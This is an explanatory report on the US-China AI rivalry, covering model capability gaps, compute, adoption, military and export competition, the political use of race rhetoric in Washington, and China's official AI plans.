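# The AI Rivalry Between the United States and China: Motives, Dangers and Room for Cooperation

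## What the United States and China are competing over in AI

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI) by a wide margin. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the most capable systems. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are some months behind, and they often release systems for anyone to use where an American company would keep them private and sell access. Politicians and journalists usually call the relationship a race, and American officials also use that word to argue for more power plants and lighter regulation.

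The United States and China are competing in at least five ways at once: to build the best AI model, to own the most computing power, to use AI most widely at home, to exploit it militarily, and to supply it to other countries. A country can lead in one of these contests and trail in another. Some specialists therefore dislike the word "race", which implies a single contest with one finishing line. In *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), a podcast from the Washington think tank Brookings, the China technology specialist Kyle Chan said that the idea "flattens everything".

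### Some terms

A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system such as ChatGPT. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer sets by processing huge amounts of text and other data on specialised chips. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. Compute is the computing power, mostly from those chips, needed to train a model and to run it whenever somebody uses it.

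The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access over the internet, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights so that anyone with the hardware can run and adapt it. David Edelman, a former White House official who appeared on the podcast with Chan, compared a closed model to a restaurant and an open one to a recipe. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that users can host an open-weight model privately, send no data back to its maker, and pay only for the compute. However, a developer who later discovers a danger cannot recall the copies.

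Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do most cognitive work at least as well as people, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. Definitions of AGI vary so much that Edelman thought one could argue that some form of it already exists, which makes it hard to treat AGI as the endpoint of the competition.

### The best model

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many standard tests, or benchmarks, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scores about 126. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026.

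A Chinese model's lag is the number of months since an American model first reached the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 in November 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had come within half a point of that at the end of March, and OpenAI's o3 had passed it in mid-April, so Kimi was about seven months behind. Epoch also found an average lag of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14. Every model at the frontier in those years was American, and the leaders were still American in late 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October, put Anthropic and OpenAI level at the top, with Google three points behind.

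Most estimates for 2026 put Chinese models between four and nine months behind American ones. Epoch AI found that from January to May the best open-weight models, which are now mostly Chinese, trailed the best closed models by four months on average. The US government's testing centre put DeepSeek's V4 Pro eight months behind and said the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted that the centre probably has a political agenda and that independent measurements showed a roughly constant gap. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put the model at least four months behind, and more probably six. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned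 of a lag of up to nine months.

Reports of near parity mostly rest on percentages. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March. China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, reported in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that Bloomberg Intelligence had put the gap at about 3 percent in the autumn. The article also quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who puts the lag at two to three months. These percentages conflict with estimates of longer lags less than they seem to, because the size of a percentage gap depends on where a test's designers happened to set zero. At the end of 2025, the best Chinese models on Epoch's index were about 6 percent below the best American one, a gap that represented more than half a year of progress.

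Rankings can also change quickly. On 26 October, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth on the index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, three points from the top. According to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), by 8 December the top ten was entirely American and the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was 18 points behind. Part of the change came from a new version of the index, which gives 55 percent of its weight to complex tasks that a model must carry through many steps by itself, and 60 percent to unpublished questions. The rest reflected real changes in performance, as the best American score rose seven points in little more than a month while the best Chinese score rose one. Developers find it harder to train for questions they have never seen, so the new version may have revealed a weakness that the old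 one missed. Mowshowitz had already suspected that Kimi K3 did better on benchmarks than in practical work.

Around six months is a reasonable central estimate of the gap in December 2026, and anything from four to nine is defensible. Six months now represents a larger difference in capability than it used to, because the frontier is advancing faster. Epoch AI measured a rise of 14 points a year from September 2024, while the best score rose about 20 points between November 2025 and November 2026.

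Whether a lead of that size matters depends largely on whether leads compound. If AI does a growing share of the work of building the next AI, the country with the better models may improve them faster, and the follower may never catch up. This is the best argument for taking the race seriously, and there is some evidence for it. Huxiu cites Anthropic's estimate that the share of its research and development led by its model Claude rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent. Bogaart and colleagues acknowledge that such work could speed up progress but call Fable's unusually high score "just one data point". If leads do not compound, a six-month lead is a commercial advantage that the follower can keep eroding, and the other contests matter more.

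### Computing power and money

The American lead in compute is much larger. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production data that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips. One of China's largest AI data centres, which runs on Huawei chips, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one. American limits on chip sales to China are a large part of the reason for the gap.

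China has the advantage in electricity. It produced 31.7 percent of the world's supply in 2023, more than double the American output, according to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis from CSIS, another Washington think tank. Edelman observed that American companies now describe data centres by the power they draw, and that new power plants wait a long time to connect to the American grid. For now, chips constrain China more than electricity constrains the United States, but that could change if Chinese chips improve faster than the American grid grows.

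Private investment is even more lopsided. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives the Stanford figures for private AI investment as $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The same index counted 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones, as Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reported. Some Chinese developers probably do get more out of each dollar, but the 23-to-one investment ratio overstates the difference because it leaves out state money, which plays a bigger part in China. Revenue may be a better guide to what companies can afford next. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

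That smaller income supports more companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier and a changing group of dozens in China. A setback at one American company would therefore matter more than a setback at one Chinese company.

### Use across the economy

Many analysts think China cares more about diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use, than about reaching AGI. Chan described Chinese policymakers as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they regard AI as a powerful general technology and want it in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. The State Council set out China's national programme for this, called AI Plus, in August 2025.

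The surveys that CSIS collected give conflicting results on which country uses AI more widely. One from July 2024 found that 83 percent of Chinese organisations used generative AI, against 65 percent of American ones. In March 2025, McKinsey found nearly equal rates, 56 percent in Greater China and 57 percent in North America. Microsoft counted people instead of organisations and found in November 2025 that 26.3 percent of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 15.4 percent of working-age Chinese. Because China has a much larger population, its lower rate still amounts to about 150 million people, against 58 million Americans. The rates are more relevant to productivity per worker, while the totals matter more to companies that want data from users.

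Physical equipment is a clearer measure. China had about 2,027,000 factory robots at work in 2024. The United States had about 394,000, but it leads in cloud computing, the rented computing through which most businesses would get AI. Google, Microsoft and Amazon hold more than half of the world market. Neither country leads overall in diffusion, because the leader differs between industries such as car manufacturing and insurance.

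### Military use

Armed forces publish little about what their AI can do, so outsiders cannot rank them confidently. Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives in written testimony that China's military and security agencies have long sought AI for both defence and attack. The closest public measure is of cyber capabilities, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* places GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed models.

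Hacking also illustrates the security dilemma, an idea from international relations. One state acts to protect itself, another feels less safe and responds in kind, and both can end up less secure than before, even if neither wants a conflict. Suppose one government buys a model that finds flaws in software, intending only to repair its own networks. The same model can find flaws in a rival's networks. The rival cannot see the government's intentions and has to plan for the capability, so it builds a similar tool, which gives the first government a new reason to worry.

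### Supplying other countries

Finally, the two countries are competing over whose AI the rest of the world uses. American companies mainly sell access to closed models, while Chinese companies offer open-weight models, which DW, the German broadcaster, describes as built on "good enough" technology. Even some American companies use Chinese models. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and Edelman said that American firms privately admit to running Chinese models, despite their unease, because these cost 5 percent as much.

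By October 2026 DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many models. China Daily put its traffic at about 85 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in 30 days. But OpenRouter covers only part of the market, and judging by the revenue figures above, heavy use of cheap models brings in little money. Chinese models' price advantage has also become less secure. In the December tests that Huxiu describes, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at an average cost of $1.01 a task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08.

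Buyers have political worries about both suppliers. European governments fear that Washington could cut off access to American models and that Chinese models carry hidden security risks, Edelman said. Beijing presents its offer as generosity. In Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond the AI race* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University contrasts treating AI as a strategic asset with treating it as a global public good. Xiao cites a new World AI Cooperation Organization and 5,000 training places for developing countries as evidence of the second approach. Cheap models and training places also win customers and influence, so the two approaches differ less than Xiao suggests.

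### Main dates

- **July 2017:** China's State Council publishes the New Generation AI Development Plan.
- **October 2022:** The United States restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **January 2025:** DeepSeek releases its R1 model, and American technology shares lose about $1 trillion in value.
- **August 2025:** The State Council sets out AI Plus.
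- **July 2026:** Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.
- **9 November 2026:** Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2, which sets a new record on Epoch's index.
- **November 2026:** Shenzhen hosts the annual summit of Asia-Pacific leaders.

### Telling healthy rivalry from destructive rivalry

Competition between two countries can be good or bad for them, and the word "race" can describe either. In this report, healthy rivalry leaves users or both countries better off without increasing shared dangers. In destructive rivalry, each side's effort to get ahead leaves both worse off than mutual restraint would. This distinction works best when applied to particular effects, because a single model may lower prices and also spread a hazard.

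The price of Kimi K3 is an example of healthy rivalry. The model ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on Arena's text leaderboard, which is based on people's votes on models' answers. Axios reported that Kimi K3 cost 40 percent less. Customers anywhere could choose the cheaper model or press an American supplier for a better deal. Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than that of any earlier transformative technology. Some of that decline comes from better chips and methods, so it is not all due to rivalry with China.

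Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment that illustrates destructive rivalry. Software makers often publish a security fix some time before it reaches users. In an offline test, GLM-5.3, a model with public weights, studied such fixes for the Firefox browser, which has over 200 million users. It worked out which flaws the fixes repaired and built web pages that could steal files from a visitor's computer. It succeeded against six recent versions of Firefox, with no human help and for about $1,000 each.

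No single company has much reason to hold back. Z.ai wins users by publishing its weights, and if it waited, another open-weight developer could take them. American companies win customers by building more capable models, which open models match about half a year later. People in both countries who use the exposed browsers would be safer if developers on both sides withheld such abilities until the fixes had spread. This judgment is uncertain because nobody has tried such restraint. Defenders can also run GLM-5.3, and if they find and close the holes faster than attackers use them, its release could do more good than harm.

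## How the race with China became an argument in American politics

Since 2017, news from China has influenced American AI policy several times, in much the same way. China's government publishes a plan, or a Chinese company releases an impressive model. American executives, think tanks and official commissions explain what it means for the United States, and politicians cite their explanations when asking for money, chip controls or lighter regulation. The Chinese event is usually real, and most of the disagreement is about how to interpret it. For example, a plan for economic growth can be mistaken for a bid to reach AGI first.

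### From a Chinese plan to American chip controls

In July 2017, China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the journalist Yi-Ling Lu says American fears of losing a race began with that plan. The think tank CSIS and the defence contractor Booz Allen compared the contest to the space race in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar case to American intelligence officials in 2017. He said that his company had to match an "AGI Manhattan Project" already under way in China, and that this would take billions in public funding. One official later concluded that the claim about China was "just being used as a sales pitch".

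Defence companies also cited China when they asked the Pentagon to spend more on AI. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which prepares data for training models, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

The National Security Commission on AI, an official body chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, then took up the warning. It reported in 2021 that China's progress "should concern all Americans". The commission wanted more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon AI spending, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI suppliers, and tighter limits on exports of chipmaking equipment. Technology companies stood to gain from the first three, and Lu notes that many of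 the commission's members were industry insiders.

The commission also supplied people, including Jason Matheny, one of a small group of officials whom *WIRED* credited with the key work on chip controls. The analyst Paul Triolo writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that the group at first worried that anybody might misuse advanced AI, but during 2021 and 2022 came to worry mainly that China would misuse it, or would reach AGI first and gain some lasting advantage. The Biden administration imposed its chip controls in October 2022.

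ChatGPT appeared a month later and made AGI a much more common topic in Washington. Lu lists three ideas that spread among officials: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to dominate everyone else. These ideas gave the chip controls a clearer purpose, but the controls were already in force.

### A reason not to regulate

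Companies had meanwhile begun to cite China when Congress threatened to regulate them. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained millions of users' data. He warned that restricting innovations such as facial recognition would make the country "fall behind Chinese competitors". According to Responsible Statecraft, the investor Marc Andreessen said that in private, officials who favour regulating AI change their minds when China comes up and start saying "we need to beat the Chinese".

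Witnesses did not always make the same point about China. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, includes testimony from Rijul Gupta, the head of DeepMedia AI, who warned senators against "adopting regulations that China has put in place". Zuckerberg had implied that Chinese companies would win because their rules were looser, whereas Gupta treated those rules as an example of harmful state control. If Chinese rules are as heavy as Gupta suggested, American regulation would not necessarily give China the lead.

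The best-known use of the argument came in California in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 would have required AI companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their representatives because the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His stated objection was that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how people used them. It is unclear how much the warnings about China influenced him.

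In November 2024, the race with China was again used to argue for public funding. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made 32 recommendations. MeriTalk reported that the first was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Seven years earlier, Altman had told officials that China had such a project. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, who also advised the head of the defence software company Palantir, argued that countries which exploit rapid technological change first can often shift the balance of power.

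Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had required companies to report some safety information. DeepSeek released R1 the same day. David Sacks, then Trump's chief AI adviser, said the model showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, which had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

The White House then asked the public what its new AI Action Plan should contain. OpenAI replied in March that the American industry was approaching AGI while the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". China's 2017 plan had also set a goal for 2030, but the goal was leadership in AI generally. Mentioning the date alongside AGI makes it read like a Chinese deadline for building AGI.

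OpenAI attached a long list of requests to this warning. *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* (Meyer, 2025) reported that the company wanted relief from copyright rules and state AI laws. MLex's *OpenAI calls for US to ban AI models produced by China* (2025) reported that it also wanted the government to consider banning Chinese models such as DeepSeek's. Lu counted more than 30 mentions of China in the submission, with at least one supporting every proposal. Other companies used the argument too. Just Security reported that Anthropic asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 and warned that developers might otherwise train their models in authoritarian countries.

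In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters of the ban warned that without it the United States would lose an arms race to China. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to one, which shows that this argument has limits even in a Congress where both parties are hostile to China.

The Trump administration published its Action Plan, "Winning the Race", in July 2025. Its first line says the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. The administration promised to remove regulatory barriers, speed up the building of data centres, discourage state AI laws and buy more AI, especially for the Pentagon. In August, Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched a political fund called Leading the Future. It raised over $100 million to support sympathetic candidates and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

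A year later the release of Kimi K3 set off the same sequence. David Sacks, who had left the White House by then, called the model proof that regulation and bans on data centres are "how you lose the AI race".

Even if there is a race, it does not follow that the United States should regulate less. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, points out that this conclusion needs three assumptions: that a lead gained through deregulation will last, that safety rules slow companies down enough to matter, and that the extra speed helps national security more than the lack of rules harms it. He thinks all three are false. The evidence against the first is fairly good, since Chinese companies have kept matching American models within months. Whether the second is true depends on the rule. Having to report test results would slow a large company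 only a little, but a ban on training with copyrighted books could slow it a great deal.

### Who benefits, and who believes it

Two studies have examined the race argument closely. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University wrote the first, *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (May 2025), and co-wrote the second, *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), with Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. The second study, on which Lu's article draws, traces the argument through newspaper advertisements, company papers and congressional testimony, and compares it with what the people making it wanted and got. It also tracks appointments, donations and contracts.

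They found two groups of advocates. The group with influence under Biden included Schmidt, the research organisation RAND, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Anthropic. Many of them expected AGI soon and wanted to keep chips from China. Under Trump, investors and companies such as Andreessen Horowitz and Scale AI had closer ties to the White House, and they prioritised lighter regulation and wider sales of American technology. The foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded several members of the first group. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which Hashim edits, as Lu discloses.

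This kind of research can show what people said, to whom, and what they asked for, but not whether they meant it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the free world's survival depended on beating China to superintelligence. He then started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres and reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. Someone might start such a fund whether or not they believed the essay. Private messages would be better evidence of sincerity, as would cases where companies made the argument against their own commercial interests. Lu accepts that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns".

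Influence is also hard to prove. The Action Plan resembles OpenAI's requests, but the White House (2025) published over 10,000 comments on the plan, and many other companies wanted similar things. The timing suggests that the government also influenced OpenAI. According to *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), Trump ordered officials to remove obstacles to AI development within days of taking office, about seven weeks before OpenAI's submission. OpenAI opened that submission by quoting Trump's order on "global dominance", so the company was at least partly repeating the government's own views.

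### The case that the leader wins lasting power

The race argument may be correct whether or not companies profit from it. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) set out its strongest version, a three-step argument they call the dominance doctrine.

First, leads compound once AI does most AI research. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of "mere months could be decisive". Second, the leading country applies its AI to weapons. It might build missile defences that stop a nuclear counterattack, disable an enemy's forces by hacking, or produce huge swarms of coordinated drones. The researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compared such a country to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Third, the leading country can make everybody else stop, by force or threat. Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefer a deal in which democracies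 win first and then offer their rivals benefits in exchange for restraint.

Supporters of this view think the United States could lose. Aschenbrenner expected China to be "a formidable adversary", and the danger of losing makes the matter urgent for him. If the doctrine has even a modest chance of being right, a Chinese victory could be permanent, whereas the United States could reverse a mistaken policy on copyright or data centres.

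A milder version of the argument does not depend on superintelligence. Anthropic argues in *2028* (2026) that AI will soon be powerful enough to shift the balance of power and to let governments repress their citizens on an unprecedented scale. The company considers it "essential" that the United States and its allies stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. Drexel (2026) argues in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* that Britain's lead in the industrial revolution helped spread British law, language and institutions, and that a Chinese lead in AI might likewise spread surveillance and censorship. Chinese regulations already require AI systems to uphold "core socialist values".

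Bill Drexel, of the conservative Hudson Institute, nevertheless doubts that either country will pull far ahead. Chinese developers follow too closely, and the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which many of the bomb's developers expected to last, ended after four years. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence (reported in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Others expect spies to reduce any lead. Many AI researchers also dispute the dominance doctrine's assumption that the winner can control its own superintelligence.

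Ó hÉigeartaigh does not reject the doctrine entirely. Amadori and colleagues quote him as saying that AI may "plausibly" reach a point where the leader can keep its advantage indefinitely. The "fiction" in his title is the claim that the United States and China are already racing each other to that point.

The gap between American and Chinese models has stayed steady, which is evidence against a runaway lead so far. This evidence is not conclusive, because under the doctrine the gap should widen only once AI does most of the research, which it does not yet do even at Anthropic. The milder version of the doctrine has better support, since governments already use AI for surveillance and war, and it matters which governments have the best systems. But it implies a long competition in which a lead of a few months is seldom decisive, so it is a weaker reason to give up safety rules.

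### The same premise, opposite chip policies

People who agree that America must win the race disagree about whether to sell China chips. Amodei wants tighter controls and warns that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. According to Rosen (2026), in *Our AI Race with China*, the security specialist Dmitri Alperovitch asked Congress in April 2026 to strictly enforce the ban on advanced chips so that "we do not arm the enemy".

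Nvidia, which designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, calls the export controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on "the American technology stack", meaning American chips, software and models. He preferred having Chinese AI run on American chips to giving Beijing a reason to develop its own. The R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* argues that badly explained export controls are part of the reason some other countries are replacing American suppliers.

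The two groups disagree about what winning means. Denying China chips for the next few years could settle the contest if AGI is that close and the first country to build it wins permanently. But if the winner is whoever supplies the most customers, each blocked sale is one that Huawei could make instead. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", a view that removes the main reason for denying China chips. Each position also suits the companies that hold it, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

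In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200, then the company's second most powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. Phenomenal World (2025) had already described Washington in October as moving from denying technology to its rival towards exporting the whole American technology stack. The administration still called the competition a race, but that description can be used to support either policy.

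### One race or several

In *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs in January 2026, Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, argues that the two countries could each lead in different areas rather than one winning outright, which he calls "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity". He thinks the H200 decision makes this more likely, because Chinese companies can use the chips to spread slightly weaker but cheaper technology around the world.

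Kahl still thinks the United States has to compete. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, which he and Mitre published in July 2025, lists at least five races that the country should try to win. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist at the Asia Society, also calls the competition real, but questions whether it has a fixed finishing line or would give the winner a permanent advantage. The writer Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, wants both countries to "win the AI future", by which he means building good models and getting people to use them. Many critics of the word "race" want the United States to compete harder in areas such as manufacturing and electricity.

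David Edelman, the former White House official, said on the Brookings podcast that both sides use the idea of a race as a tool. He thought that American politicians mostly use it to justify policies they have already chosen, but that in China the race is "more baked into the dynamic" because there is a political and economic need to compete. His view is compatible with that of Lu, who finds little sign that Beijing is racing to AGI, since a government can be determined to catch up with the United States in technology and care little about AGI.

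### Whether the story can make itself true

Ó hÉigeartaigh's most serious charge is that the race story could be a self-fulfilling prophecy. American leaders say that China is racing to AGI and act accordingly. Chinese leaders see this, conclude that the United States wants to dominate them, and start racing too, which makes the Americans appear to have been right from the beginning. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports a similar argument from contributors to a Cambridge anthology, who hold that the arms-race idea gets its power less from being accurate than from its ability to fulfil itself.

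Some evidence suggests that the language has effects in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant told a meeting there that the plan's first line made life very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. Xiao Qian writes in the Tsinghua CISS essay that race talk can deepen the security dilemma and make officials less willing to share information about risks. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that the race framing "crowds out room" for more useful policy. These people want cooperation, and Xiao's university is a state institution. Their views are better evidence of how Chinese safety specialists interpret the rhetoric than of how Xi Jinping does.

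There is little sign so far that the prophecy has come true and that China's leaders have turned towards AGI because of what Americans said or did. AI Plus, which the State Council published a month after the Action Plan, does not mention AGI. The five-year plan of March 2026 contains only a cautious promise to explore paths to general AI, and Lu found no concerted government attempt to pool the country's computing power for such a project. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still judged that China did not appear "bent on racing to superintelligence". The American story cannot have created China's wish to lead the world in AI either, because the 2017 plan, which set that goal, came before it.

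The argument that talk of a race is a self-fulfilling prophecy is stronger for chips. Kyle Chan said on the Brookings podcast that American controls have given Beijing a strong reason to make its own. A self-sufficient China will look more like the rival that Washington feared. But Beijing was responding to a ban, and might have done the same if American officials had never used the word "race".

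This makes the claim hard to test. If China starts a national AGI project in 2027, the cause could be American speeches, the chip controls or the power of the latest American models. No such project is known so far, but that could be because China is short of chips or is keeping the project secret. The prophecy is a reasonable warning, but the evidence does not yet show that it has come true.

The story has clearer effects in the United States, because it makes working with China politically riskier. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel with two Chinese scientists and called for international cooperation on AI regulation. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. The following week *The Wall Street Journal* reported that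 Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

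## What the Chinese government says it wants AI for

Chinese official documents mostly present AI as a way to keep the economy growing and care for an ageing population, but they also set goals for technological independence and world leadership. Americans who believe the two countries are in a race tend to quote the passages about leadership, while those who doubt it tend to quote the ones about hospitals and factories.

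The government has set out its aims most fully in the 2017 AI plan and two later documents. The first is the founding text of AI Plus, the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), in which China's cabinet instructs ministries and provinces. The second is the national Five-Year Plan of March 2026, available in English as EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. It covers subjects as varied as flood control and football, but AI is much more prominent than before. In DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments from Stanford University, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, up from six in the previous one.

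### From the 2017 plan to the Five-Year Plan

The 2017 plan, which alarmed Washington, came a year after AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. In it, the State Council set the goal of world leadership in AI by 2030 and called AI a new focus of international competition. The plan already had domestic aims as well. It listed ageing among China's problems and proposed using AI in schools, hospitals and elder care.

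AI Plus is more specific about how people should use the technology. It covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, government, and global cooperation. The State Council wants more than 70 percent adoption of "new generation smart terminal devices" and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. These targets are less demanding than they sound, because the devices include AI-enabled phones, computers and cars, and China can get part of the way there as people replace their phones.

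Local governments have nonetheless adopted the targets. The Chongqing Municipal People's Government, which governs about 32 million people, repeats the 90 percent goal in its AI plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026). The plan also sets a local goal of core AI industries worth more than 250 billion yuan (about $35 billion) by 2030.

The AI Plus text and the Five-Year Plan have much the same aims at home:

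| Aim | AI Plus (August 2025) | Five-Year Plan (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | AI as "a major growth pole" by 2030 | "revolutionary advances in productivity" |
| Ageing | AI for companionship and "supporting elder care" | "intelligent assistive devices" in care homes |
| Health care | "high-quality health assistants accessible to all" | AI-assisted diagnosis in "primary-level healthcare institutions" |
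| Education | "smart learning partners and virtual teachers" | "precision teaching, personalized learning, and intelligent tutoring" |
| Government | "proactive planning of services" and automated paperwork | AI models in offices, in a "safe, prudent, and orderly manner" |
| Self-reliance | "breakthrough innovation in AI chips" | "unconventional measures" to master chips and other key technologies |
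| World standing | "internationally influential open-source projects" | "a leading or co-leading position globally in more fields" of science |

The Five-Year Plan puts more weight on foreign pressure. It had to account for American chip controls, most of which came after the previous plan. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, calls the new technology agenda "sharper" and "more security-driven". But the wording on leadership is looser than in 2017. The government wants China to lead or share the lead in more fields, and the chapters on AI set no date for leading the world. None of the plan's 20 main indicators measures AI directly. The nearest is the share of GDP from core digital industries, which the government expects to rise from 10.5 to 12.5 percent.

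### The problems at home

China has fewer people of working age every year. The risk-analysis firm RANE, citing China's statistics bureau, puts the number at 851 million in 2025, down 0.8 percent from 2024. More than 300 million people, over a fifth of the population, are 60 or older, and there are fewer people to care for the growing number who need it.

Officials hope that robots will take jobs that employers struggle to fill, and that software will keep old people company and monitor their health. But they do not expect AI to replace medical staff. Under the Five-Year Plan, the number of doctors should rise from 3.1 to 3.7 per 1,000 people by 2030, and registered nurses from 4.3 to 5.1. The government also intends to raise the retirement age gradually, which would slow the fall in the number of workers without any new technology.

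China's economy is growing more slowly than in the 2000s, when annual rates near 10 percent were common. GDP rose 5 percent in 2025 to 140.19 trillion yuan, according to the State Council's *政府工作报告* (2026), the premier's annual report. The government wants GDP per head in 2035 to be double its 2020 level, which requires average growth of about 4.7 percent a year. It can no longer rely on building homes and roads to get there, because the property market has slumped and many local governments are deep in debt. It wants to rely instead on "new quality productive forces", the leadership's phrase for growth driven by technology rather than more labour and construction. The State Council lists speeding up the development of these forces as one purpose of AI Plus.

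About 32 percent of the population still lives in the countryside, where the Five-Year Plan acknowledges that modernisation is "lagging behind". The plan proposes 1,000 county networks in which hospitals and clinics share medical imaging, heart tests and laboratory work. These networks would also make AI easier to use, because a village patient's scan would already be digital and diagnostic software could check it before a specialist in the county town did. The State Council wants to extend AI products to rural areas for similar reasons, though clinics would still need staff to treat the conditions the software finds.

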